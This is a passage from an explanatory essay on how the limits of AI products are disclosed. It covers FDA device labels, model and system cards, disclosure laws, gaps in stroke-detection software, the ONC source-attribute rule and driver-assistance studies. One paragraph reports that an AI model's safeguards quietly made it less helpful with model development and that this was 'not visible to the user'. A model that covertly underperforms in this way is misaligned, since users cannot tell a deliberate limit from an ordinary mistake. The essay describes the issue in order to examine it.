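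The 4.4% figure excludes another 102 devices whose labels use general wording such as "all ages". Including them brings the share of devices whose labels expressly cover children in some form to about 15%. But general wording is weak evidence that a company tested its device on children. None of the 102 submissions listed a registered clinical trial where a reader could check who took part. Children may still have been included in the tests, since companies often test on existing images without registering a trial.

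Labels may also inherit omissions from older devices. A company using the 510(k) process has to show that its device has the same intended use as an older one, so it may be easiest to copy the older device's wording. If that wording doesn't mention age, the new label won't either, even if the old device was a simple image viewer and the new one uses a model trained on adults.

### Looking for the evidence behind the label

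If a doctor can't tell from the indications whether a device suits a child, checking the public summary to see who took part in the tests often doesn't help. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found a reported clinical performance study for 505 of 903 AI devices. Only 117 of those studies had information on age subgroups, which is 23% of the reported studies and 13% of all the devices.

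Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined summaries for 691 devices cleared by July 2023 and found that 95.5% reported no demographic characteristics of the test patients and more than half gave no sample size. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a company tested a patient group and found no problem, tested it and left out the results, or never tested it.

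Lin and colleagues found separate results for patient groups, such as men and women, in 19% of summaries from 2021 onwards, up from 2.5% before. This increase may partly explain why Windecker and colleagues, who included another year of devices, found more information about age. The two teams also counted different things, so the difference between their findings isn't reliable evidence of a trend.

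A device's marketing can give a different impression from its public regulatory documents. An early study, *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023), compared marketing with 510(k) summaries for 119 software-heavy devices cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. It classed 15 devices (12.6%) as discrepant because their marketing advertised AI or related features that the clearance summary didn't describe as AI. One was an ultrasound system advertised as having "cutting-edge AI", although its summary mentioned only an algorithm.

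This is evidence about how companies described their technology several years ago. Clark and colleagues didn't check whether companies promoted their devices for patients or tasks outside the cleared uses, so the 12.6% isn't a rate of off-label marketing. For example, their comparison wouldn't detect a company that advertised its AI accurately but implied that software cleared only for adults also works for children.

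### What summaries can't show about full labels

These studies relied mainly on public documents, which limits what they can show about the labels that hospitals receive. The finding that 59.6% of indications don't mention age is the strongest evidence, because the indications are part of the label. But the manual may give an age limit elsewhere, perhaps in a precaution that the company hasn't tested the device in children.

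The 95.5% figure for demographics comes from summaries, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge may leave out information that the FDA received. They add that the devices' instructions for use "did not yield relevant information" for their analysis, but don't explain whether the instructions lacked demographics or were unsuitable for some other reason. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of companies tested without recording patients' demographics, or what share of full labels omit them.

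Studies based on summaries probably overstate how many gaps are missing from labels, because a full label can contain exclusions that the summary leaves out. IDx-DR's full label, for example, has an exclusion for pregnancy that its summary omits. Nobody seems to have measured how large the overstatement is. To find out, researchers would have to compare the full instructions with the summaries for a large sample of devices.

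Researchers might start with Europe, where the Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers with a website to keep up-to-date safety and performance information on it. AI devices are hard to find there, however, because Europe has no dedicated public list of authorised ones, as Windecker and colleagues note. Researchers could take products from the FDA's list that are also sold in Europe and read their European instructions, although the intended uses may differ between the two markets.

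## How general AI models' gaps are recorded in model cards

Unlike medical device labels, model cards for general AI models don't go to a regulator before publication, and developers largely decide for themselves what to put under each heading. Model cards are also harder to write, because one language model may be used in both a homework tutor and a warehouse robot, built by companies its developer doesn't know, while a label for fracture software can name the patients it is for.

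### What the original template asks for

The template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has nine headings, three of which are well suited to recording gaps. The first is intended use, which includes an entry for out-of-scope uses. They meant that entry to address likely confusions, such as a similar technology that people might mistake the model for. In one sample entry, they limit an image classifier to black-and-white pictures and refer people with colour pictures to another classifier from the same research group.

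Developers should record any relevant groups missing from the test data under the caveats heading at the end of the card.

The factors heading is a less obvious place to look for gaps but can reveal more. Under it, developers list everything they expect to affect the model's performance, list what they measured, and explain any difference. The sample card for smile-detection software names eight factors: gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. It gives results only for gender and age, because no public set of smile photographs had labels for the other six. Those six count as deliberate gaps because the developers knew that the evidence was missing. A reader can find such gaps by comparing the two lists, even if the card doesn't discuss them.

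Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They thought it unlikely that anyone would soon standardise cards strictly enough to prevent misleading ones.

### System cards

Some large AI companies now publish *system cards*, which describe a model and its safeguards. They are much longer than the one or two pages Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026).

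The extra pages mostly cover safety risks. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6* system card as a report on its work to understand and reduce those risks before deployment. Many of them come from the model doing something too well, such as helping with a cyberattack, so a hospital could read hundreds of pages without learning whether the model can summarise notes in Polish.

Information about one model can also be spread over several documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card and covers GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the card for a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

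### Four kinds of sentence

Suppose again that a developer releases a language model that is weak in Welsh. Its card could contain any of these sentences:

- "You may not use the model for services in Welsh."
- "The model answers 61% of our test questions correctly in Welsh and 84% in English."
- "We have not tested the model in Welsh."
- "We decided not to support Welsh."

All of them could appear under limitations or out-of-scope uses, but a company planning a Welsh helpline would learn something different from each.

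The company learns from the ban what the developer permits, but not whether the model is bad at Welsh. The test scores are more useful because the company can decide whether 61% is good enough.

The statement "We have not tested the model in Welsh" discloses that evidence is missing, but the model might still work well in Welsh. A company reading the model card also can't tell whether the developer plans to run the tests.

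Only "We decided not to support Welsh" plainly discloses a deliberate gap. The company then knows not to wait for a fix. *Building Trust* proposes a "Scope" entry for such statements, partly so that people who report hazards know which ones the producer has already declined to address. But the company still can't learn from this statement what the model will do when a customer writes in Welsh.

Many cards use the phrase "not intended for", which could mean any of the four. Mitchell and colleagues' own sample card for software that detects toxic comments describes it as "not intended for fully automated moderation". The software may make too many mistakes to work alone, or its makers may think a person should always be involved. The difference would matter to a website that can't afford moderators.

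### Bans in recent cards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) is the card for a model that helps robots understand their surroundings. It tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare, transportation or other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. The ban's limits are vague, and it might well cover a robot that lifts heavy boxes in a warehouse. Google DeepMind probably doesn't consider the model reliable enough for such work, but the card doesn't give a failure rate or describe a situation in which the model fails.

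A pure ban is easier to recognise when a developer sells the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model, and Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The safeguards would be unnecessary if the model were bad at those tasks.

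When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its *System Card* described safeguards that made the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, and said they "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. A programmer who hadn't read about the safeguards in the card couldn't have told whether poor help with such a model was caused by them or by an ordinary mistake.

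Anthropic soon changed this. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for the same models, dated June 11, records an update to the safeguards. According to a copy of the revised text, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the safeguards now make the system fall back to one of the company's Opus models and are the same kind as Fable's other safeguards.

### Known limitations, by reference

The known limitations entry for Gemini Robotics ER 2 refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), which refers them to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which refers them to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). The limitations listed there are that the model may hallucinate (make things up), that it is occasionally slow or times out, and that its training data stops at January 2025. None of them is specific to robots. Google DeepMind also refers to a separate technical report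 on the safety of the robotics model, which may be more specific.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) starts a longer chain, which runs through *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* before joining the same three cards. The company recommends the model for "production-ready agents", meaning programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. None of the six known-limitations entries along the chain includes a limit specific to agents.

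Hallucination is a weakness of every language model, so a warning that gives no rate or example of when it happens resembles the line in a car manual that the driver is responsible at all times. The newer entries also mention that Google DeepMind is working to improve resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, but this describes the company's efforts without disclosing a particular limit.

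More specific weaknesses sometimes appear under other headings. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" among the model's main risks, two pages after its known limitations. Chatbot developers would want to know this but could easily miss it.

### Languages and cutoff dates

The model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash reports a weakness in languages other than English. On an automated test of whether the model follows safety policies in several languages, it scored 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor. Google DeepMind adds that its staff reviewed the failures by hand and found that they were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. But the card doesn't name the languages, and it gives only the change in the score, so the violation rate might have risen from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%. A Welsh company can't tell from this whether the model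 is safe to use in Welsh.

The cutoff date for training data is one of the few deliberate gaps that developers disclose routinely. Developers have to stop collecting data at some point, and they release the model knowing that it lacks information about later events. When the card gives one date, a user can usually recognise a question that falls after it. The entry for Gemini 3.8 Flash is less clear. The cutoff is March 2026, but the model's knowledge of some domains, which the entry doesn't list, may end in January 2025. A user who asks about a law passed in the summer of 2025 can't know in advance whether the model has information about it.

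### Settings that developers didn't test

A model can behave differently depending on how much computing it uses for each answer, and developers don't run every test at every setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* (2026) covers both the ordinary model and GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model making several parallel attempts at each answer. OpenAI generally treated the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's. It tested Pro separately only where it judged that the extra computing could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

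This amounts to saying "we did not test this" and giving a reason. The reason could be wrong, like an assumption in a safety case, but readers can question it because OpenAI disclosed it.

*GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that OpenAI ran its safety tests, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings its models use in deployment, because these settings account for the vast majority of use. It measured capabilities at the highest settings. The safety tests therefore provide no results at high settings for companies that run the model that way. More reasoning might well make the model safer, but these results can't confirm it. Testing the most common settings is sensible if testing time is limited, but it leaves the least evidence for the minority who use the model differently.

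The entry in Google's *MedGemma 1.5 model card* is the closest of these to a plain disclosure. Google writes that MedGemma, an open medical model announced in January 2026, "has not been evaluated or optimized for multi-turn applications", meaning conversations in which the model has to keep track of earlier exchanges. Google thus discloses both that it hasn't tested the model for such conversations and that it chose to release it without preparing it for them. A developer planning a chatbot for patients would immediately see that this applies to their product, though the sentence doesn't describe what tends to go wrong after the first question.

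Google DeepMind is vaguer about clinical use. It says MedGemma's outputs are not intended to directly inform diagnosis or treatment, and that the model is not intended for use without appropriate validation and adaptation. Other companies are responsible for that validation and adaptation, and the condition may be hard to enforce, since Google Research reports millions of downloads of MedGemma and hundreds of versions made by other people.

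### How often developers fill in the entries

Four studies have checked model cards on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) and *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) used data from 2022. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used data from early 2026. Chae and colleagues studied *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

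| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | Keyword search for sections | 17.4% had a limitations section |
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 378 cards chosen at random, July 2022 | Two people sorted the sections by hand | 52.4% had a heading for intended use and 0.3% had one for caveats |
| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded open-weight models, January 2026 | Keyword search for safety terms, and checks for use policies and licences | 99.6% had a card, 75.2% had safety-specific fields and 21.2% had a use policy |
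| Wu and colleagues | 18 popular cards, February 2026 | Keyword search | 12 had content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse |

The 17.4% and 75.2% figures measure different things, so the rise from one to the other can't be read as progress. The first is the share of all cards, many of them for obscure models, that had a limitations section. The second covers only the most popular models and counts safety-specific fields of any kind. Among the 100 most popular cards in 2022, 39% had a limitations section. The last row's result, 12 out of 18 cards, comes from a sample so small that the true share among popular cards could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 84%. The sampled cards were also more than twice as long as a typical popular card.

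Wu and colleagues found that the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models typically had cards of about 450 words, roughly twice as long as those of unpopular models. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between downloads and the number of safety-related keywords, but this is compatible with the first result because they studied only the top 500 models, all of which are popular. Among these models, the developer matters more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety terms, while those for Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, contained few.

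Even bans on certain uses can be hard to find. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences don't mention it. Most Qwen models carry a standard open-source licence that allows any use, and Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence often overrides a separate policy. A company that reads the card and the licence could reasonably conclude that no use is forbidden.

### What keyword counts can and can't show

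A keyword count of zero is good evidence that a model card omits a subject, although the developer may have covered it in a linked paper. A higher count is much weaker evidence that the card contains anything useful. For example, a search for "limitations" would match the sentence "This model has no known limitations".

Some model cards also have a heading with nothing under it. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found that 31% of intended-use sections were empty. Their description of the results implies that this is a share of all 378 cards, in which case more than half of the cards with the heading had no text under it. Templates and software tools probably explain some of the empty sections, because they can insert a section without anyone writing it. Liang and colleagues traced about 85% of the environmental-impact sections in their sample to such tools.

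Even when a limitations section is filled in, it may be general. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in these sections by topic and found that 27.2% of the sections discussed limitations of the model itself, such as the longest text it accepts. Only 17.4% of cards had a limitations section, so about 5% of all cards discussed such limitations there. Among the top 100 cards, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, for example that the model isn't for production use. Chae and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that developers often warned that a model may generate harmful content but didn't describe the failures they had observed or the conditions that caused them.

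None of the four studies distinguished between bans, weaknesses, untested conditions and decisions not to support something. Someone could sort the gaps this way by reading the cards, but would see only those that developers wrote down. Counting unstated gaps would also require the developers' internal records.

Effort doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to writing a card. In an experiment, Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, and the models' weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with those of similar models. An outsider can describe a model's purpose and published test results, but usually can't know which problems its developer noticed and decided not to fix.

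### What the law requires

For years, disclosure by the largest developers depended mainly on voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to publishing its models' limitations and their appropriate and inappropriate uses. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google said on April 2 that the card was coming, but it still hadn't appeared a week later. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now includes a card for the model, last updated in June 2025.

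California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses, supported languages and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. A model card or system card can serve as the report.

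The list of languages is useful to the Welsh helpline because the absence of Welsh strongly suggests that the model doesn't support it. But the law doesn't define how well a model must perform in a language to "support" it, and doesn't require the report to list known weaknesses or untested conditions.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models. Its Article 53 documentation duty has applied to general-purpose models both above and below 10^25 operations since August 2, 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Chae and colleagues describe the Act's disclosure rules as applying mainly above 10^25 operations, but that threshold brings additional duties for models that may pose systemic risks. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose a systemic risk, so many of the models on Hugging Face may fall outside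 it.

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a model's developer must give companies that build on it enough information to understand its "capabilities and limitations", but doesn't have to publish that information. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the maximum size of inputs and some information about the training data. The list doesn't include limitations, so a developer could supply every item without mentioning a gap in, say, Welsh. To object, a regulator would have to rely on the broader wording of Article 53.

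Article 13 requires disclosure of known or foreseeable risky circumstances for finished high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The 2026 amendment deferred these duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company that builds recruitment software on a general model will then have to tell employers about the software's limits, but it can pass on only those that the model's developer has disclosed or that it has found in its own tests.

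## Whether deployers and users learn of the gaps

When the developer of a general model discloses a weakness to a recruitment company, the person reading the shortlist doesn't automatically learn about it. The company has to tell the employer, and someone in the employer's personnel department has to read the disclosure, understand it, and remember it when an affected application comes in.

A warning about a gap can get lost at several steps. Suppose it must be written down, passed on, opened, understood and remembered in time, and each step succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have. The warning then works about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the developer wrote down every gap, that would rise only to 41%.

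Those success rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured all five steps for any AI product. Researchers have measured some of the steps for drivers. For hospitals, the evidence is mostly a regulator's letter and a public dispute over whether anyone opened a set of documents. There is even less evidence for software developers.

### Stroke software that covers only some arteries

Some strokes begin with a large vessel occlusion, in which a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries. A specialist can often remove the clot with a thin tube passed through the blood vessels, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. Some hospitals therefore use software that checks brain scans for these blockages and alerts a specialist.

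Innolitics' *ContaCT*, a copy of the FDA's 2018 decision summary, describes an early product of this kind, made by Viz.ai. After a scan, the hospital's system sends ContaCT a copy. The software traces the large arteries, measures how far the injected dye has filled them, and sends an alert to a specialist's phone if the filled stretch is shorter than a set length. Meanwhile, a radiologist reads the scan as usual.

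Viz.ai tested the software on 300 scans, about half of which showed a blockage. The software flagged 87.8% of the blockages and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the other scans. For 44 patients whose records allowed a comparison, the alert went out after 7 minutes on average, compared with 59 minutes for a call from the radiologist.

About one blockage in eight produced no alert in that test, and a specialist who gets no alert can't tell whether the scan was clear or the software missed a blockage. The FDA judged that the device had no major risks, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway and a patient whom the software misses gets the usual care. This holds only if doctors draw no conclusion from the absence of an alert. If a stroke team becomes less watchful when no alert arrives, a missed patient may wait longer than they would have without the software.

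The summary lists staff using the alerts for diagnosis among the risks, and the FDA relied partly on labelling to prevent it. The limitations in the summary repeat several times that the alerts are not for diagnosis, but they don't name the arteries that the software checks. The user manual, which the summary doesn't reproduce, may name them.

In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter dated April 11, the FDA told health care providers that information from real-world use suggested they might not know what such software is for. Without naming a product, the FDA warned that the software can't rule out a blockage, so a scan without an alert may still show one. It also warned that makers may not have designed or tested a product for every artery in the brain. It advised doctors who were unsure which arteries their software covered to check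 the latest labelling or ask the manufacturer.

The limit on arteries is probably harder to remember than the fact that no software of this type diagnoses strokes, because the list of arteries can differ between products. A doctor who works at two hospitals may need to know two lists.

The FDA didn't publish the reports behind its letter, so it is unclear how common the problem was. The agency also didn't say whether doctors had never seen the label, had misread it or had forgotten it, and each would need a different remedy. A doctor who never saw the label needs the hospital to pass it on, while one who forgot it might need a reminder on the screen beside the scan.

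In July 2023 the agency added a reference to a new study of the software's performance and left its advice unchanged. The agency said it was working with manufacturers to inform providers. No published survey seems to cover what doctors knew before or after the letter, or how many read it.

### What doctors can learn from the alerts

Doctors might also discover a gap by using the software. Whether they can depends on where the blockage is.

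Blood reaches the front of the brain mainly through the internal carotid artery, which runs up the neck and feeds the middle cerebral artery. Doctors call the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery M1 and its next branches M2. Other arteries supply the back of the brain. According to *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow* (2023), most of the programs then available were intended only for the internal carotid artery and M1.

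That study compared one program with radiologists. A hospital relying on the program alone would have missed 11 blockages that specialists could have treated: one in the internal carotid artery, two in M1 and eight in M2. If the maker intended the program only for the internal carotid artery and M1, three of these misses were ordinary errors and eight were in an area the maker had deliberately left out. The doctor on duty would have seen no difference between the two kinds of miss, because the program gave no alert for either.

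Programs often do find M2 blockages, which makes the gap harder to notice. *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* (2022), a study in a large stroke network, found lower accuracy for M2 blockages. It cites a similar result for another program, StrokeViewer, which was right on 18 of 33 M2 blockages. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* (2026), a review, cites an evaluation in which sensitivity was 69.2% in M2 and more than 87.3% in M1.

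A system that sometimes handles a situation may mislead people more than one that never does, because they have seen it work. A specialist who has received phone alerts for several M2 blockages has good reason to think that the software looks for them. Similarly, a driver whose cruise control slows for stopped cars in town has good reason to think that it is designed to respond to them.

Complete failure can be just as hard to spot, though. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (2026), a meta-analysis, includes one study of blockages in the back of the brain, and the software detected none of them. The confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 0% to 20%, so there can't have been many such patients. Its specificity was 100%, meaning it raised no false alarms about those arteries, as one would expect if it never raises any alarms about them.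 A doctor who judged the software by its alerts would see nothing wrong, and would find the gap only by checking the final diagnoses for blockages that should have triggered an alert.

False alarms, by contrast, are easy to notice. If one scan in ten shows a blockage and the software performs as ContaCT did in its test, then out of 100 scans it sends about nine correct alerts and nine false ones, and misses about one blockage. The specialist sees all the false alarms but may never hear about the miss if another doctor picks it up from the radiologist's report. The 2026 review warns that frequent false alarms can lead doctors to pay less attention to alerts. They could also persuade a specialist that the software flags even doubtful cases, which would make the absence of an alert more reassuring than it should be.

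The harm a gap causes can also change after release. *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* notes that evidence has been accumulating that removing clots from M2 is safe and effective. As specialists treat more of these patients, software that checks only as far as M1 misses more people who could have been helped, even though neither the software nor its label has changed. Doctors who correctly learned years ago that the limit hardly mattered would need updated information.

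### The 31 source attributes

The United States briefly tried to put this kind of information inside the software that hospital staff routinely use. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the electronic health record systems that hospitals must use to take part in some Medicare programmes. Many of these systems include predictive tools, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

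From January 2025, the HTI-1 rule required developers of certified systems to give users access to 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool. The attributes covered who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and its known risks. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they also included intended and out-of-scope uses, so a developer that had deliberately left out a patient group had an obvious place to record it.

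The information had to be in plain language, but it didn't have to appear next to the alert. According to HIMSS, developers could display it directly, put it behind a further click or link to it. Shortly before the deadline, ONC issued a leaflet, *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), advising clinicians to tell their leadership and software developers, "show me the source attributes!" Clinicians are unlikely to come across a document while treating a patient if they have to ask for it.

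In December 2025 the agency, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to abolish this requirement, and on October 26, 2026, it released the final rule, known as HTI-5. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises another seven. One of the revised criteria contained the source attributes. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, including monitoring for performance drift (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Under the rule itself, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most changes take effect 60 days after publication, which puts the end of the source attributes at December 28, 2026.

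### Did anyone open them?

One of the agency's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the attributes during care, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the rule. The agency also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule.

In its 2025 proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ASTP/ONC wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. It also had no such evidence that the requirement had improved care, for instance by leading a hospital to drop a bad algorithm. Developers had told the agency that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the information.

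A lack of public evidence that people opened the source attributes isn't evidence that they didn't. Software can record each time a user opens a page, but developers or hospitals would hold any such records, and nobody appears to have published them. The same proposal does cite developers' usage figures for another function, which customers of Epic, a large maker of health record systems, had used to reconcile 66 million medications. ASTP/ONC gives no comparable figure for the source attributes.

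The report about clinicians also came from the companies that had to pay for the requirement, but it is plausible. A nurse with a sepsis alert and a deteriorating patient is not going to read about training data, and reading about it wouldn't improve the nurse's work.

The readers who matter may be the hospital teams responsible for governance, procurement and safety, rather than the nurse. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some made this argument. A hospital team might open the attributes once before the hospital switches a tool on, and perhaps again when something goes wrong. The attributes could therefore be useful even if only three people a year read them for a tool that is used thousands of times a day.

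The agency's earlier documents support this reply. The certification criterion in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) calls for systems to let "a limited set of identified users" activate decision-support tools, so only a few people need to make the choice. The original estimate of the rule's benefits also depended on these few people, and little on whether nurses read the attributes at the bedside. It put the savings from better sepsis prediction at up to $3 billion over ten years, assuming that health care organisations would choose more accurate tools once they could compare them.

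However, the commenters' reply is as poorly supported as the agency's claim, because no published figures show how many procurement or safety teams opened the attributes. The agency's statement also covered administrators, not only doctors and nurses. The proposal came less than a year after the attributes became available. A hospital that had chosen its sepsis tool in 2023 had little reason to consult the attributes until it next reviewed that choice, so a low count in 2025 would have shown little.

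The agency could easily have asked developers to report how often each type of user opened the attributes, and asked hospitals whether the contents had changed a decision. It ended the requirement without knowing either. Readership was only one of its reasons, though, and it might have reached the same decision on cost alone. It also objected that the rule covered developers of certified record systems but not other companies selling similar tools.

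From the end of December, a hospital will have to ask for this information itself. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and asking for them again with every update. A large hospital with an AI committee can probably do that, but a small one may lack both the staff to ask and the bargaining power to insist. It also can't always rely on a medical device label, because the FDA doesn't review many of the tools in record systems as devices.

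### What radiologists asked for instead

The Radiological Society of North America, which represents more than 52,000 imaging professionals, supported the removal. In a letter to the agency, RSNA (2026) argued that the required formats burdened developers without giving users what they needed to understand a tool or judge its effectiveness.

It then asked for a shorter standard list covering the tool's role (such as triage or measurement), its intended users and workflows, its intended patients and exclusions, and its known failure modes and common false-negative contexts (circumstances in which it tends to miss things). Nearly everything on the list would help a reader find a deliberate gap. For stroke software, the false-negative contexts would include M2 and the back of the brain, and a doctor who had read this would know not to treat the absence of a phone alert as evidence that those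 areas were clear.

The society and the commenters who opposed removal disagreed less than their positions suggest, because both wanted someone in the hospital to know what a tool can't do. They may have had different readers in mind, since a procurement team may want to know who funded a tool and a radiologist reading scans probably doesn't. Two documents might have worked better than one, with the full set of attributes for the procurement team and a few lines for the person who gets the alerts.

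RSNA has built a website where developers can voluntarily publish model cards for imaging tools. The site may help a radiologist find a card, but a developer whose product has an embarrassing gap can choose not to publish one.

### What drivers believe their cars can do

Drivers, who have no procurement team, learn about a car's limits from the dealer, the manual, the dashboard and their own driving. Researchers have for years been asking drivers what they know about these limits. The results below come from older cars and shouldn't be read as current rates.

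McDonald, Carney and McGehee surveyed owners of recent car models for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, in *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2018). Nearly 80% of those with blind-spot monitoring didn't know its limits or thought it had abilities it lacked, such as reliably detecting cyclists and fast-passing cars. About 40% didn't know the limits of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, or confused the two. Confusing them is dangerous because a driver may wait for a warning system to brake.

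Part of the problem was that many owners had not been told. Only about half of those who bought from a dealer remembered being offered training on these features. Nearly 90% of those who remembered an offer accepted it, a much higher share than would be expected to read a manual. The true acceptance rate may be lower, because people may forget an offer they turned down.

A product's name can also mislead people before they see any document. *What's in a Name?* (2020) reports a survey by Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. Teoh asked about 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe to do while using various driver-assistance systems, giving them the systems' names but not the makers'. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or fewer for each of the other four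 names. Most respondents didn't own the cars, so the survey measures people's impressions of the names rather than owners' knowledge of the systems.

In *Habits, Attitudes, and Expectations of Regular Users of Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2022), Mueller and colleagues, also at IIHS, surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems, none of which makes a car self-driving. Yet 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. The differences may partly reflect who buys each car, but regular use had not taught everyone that they had to supervise the systems.

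More recently, some Ford owners complained to the US road safety regulator that they hadn't expected their cruise control to ignore a stopped car. The complaints don't show what share of drivers would have been surprised, because people who understood the limit had no reason to complain.

### When drivers have read the warning

Ford's manual left out the 65 mph rule, so reading it wouldn't have helped. But two experiments suggest that even a clear warning may not be enough.

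In *Learning and Development of Trust, Acceptance and the Mental Model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues tested what drivers remember about adaptive cruise control (ACC). Fifteen people who had never used the system read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust in it rose, then levelled off after about five drives. They tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered.

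The finding comes from only fifteen drivers, but it is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a manual to disclose a rare hazard. Most drivers won't meet such a hazard for months or years, and by then they may have forgotten the warning. Each uneventful drive also gives them a little more reason to believe that the system can cope.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, reports the other experiment. On a test track, drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for about half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, and some got reminders from the car when they stopped paying attention. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.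 Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

These drivers saw the hazard but apparently expected the car to deal with it, until it was too late to act. An eye-tracking camera would have classed them as attentive. They had been warned, in some cases within the previous hour, but the warning did not lead them to intervene in time.

The crash rate on a test track could be higher or lower than on a public road. Drivers may brake later on a track because they trust the researchers not to let them crash, but they had also heard about the limits much more recently than an ordinary owner would have, which could make them brake sooner. The 28% figure therefore can't be taken as the share of drivers who would hit a stopped car on a motorway. Even so, a developer that counts on nearly all drivers braking would need better evidence than a sentence in the manual.

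Dashboard messages avoid the problem of memory, provided that drivers understand them. Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Training and Display Content on Level 2 Driving Automation Interface Usability* (2020). They gave half of their 80 volunteers a short introduction to the display, then showed everyone videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz. With or without the introduction, most people could tell when the cruise control had adjusted the car's speed. But many in both groups struggled to tell what was happening when the system hadn't yet detected a vehicle ahead because the vehicle was out of range.

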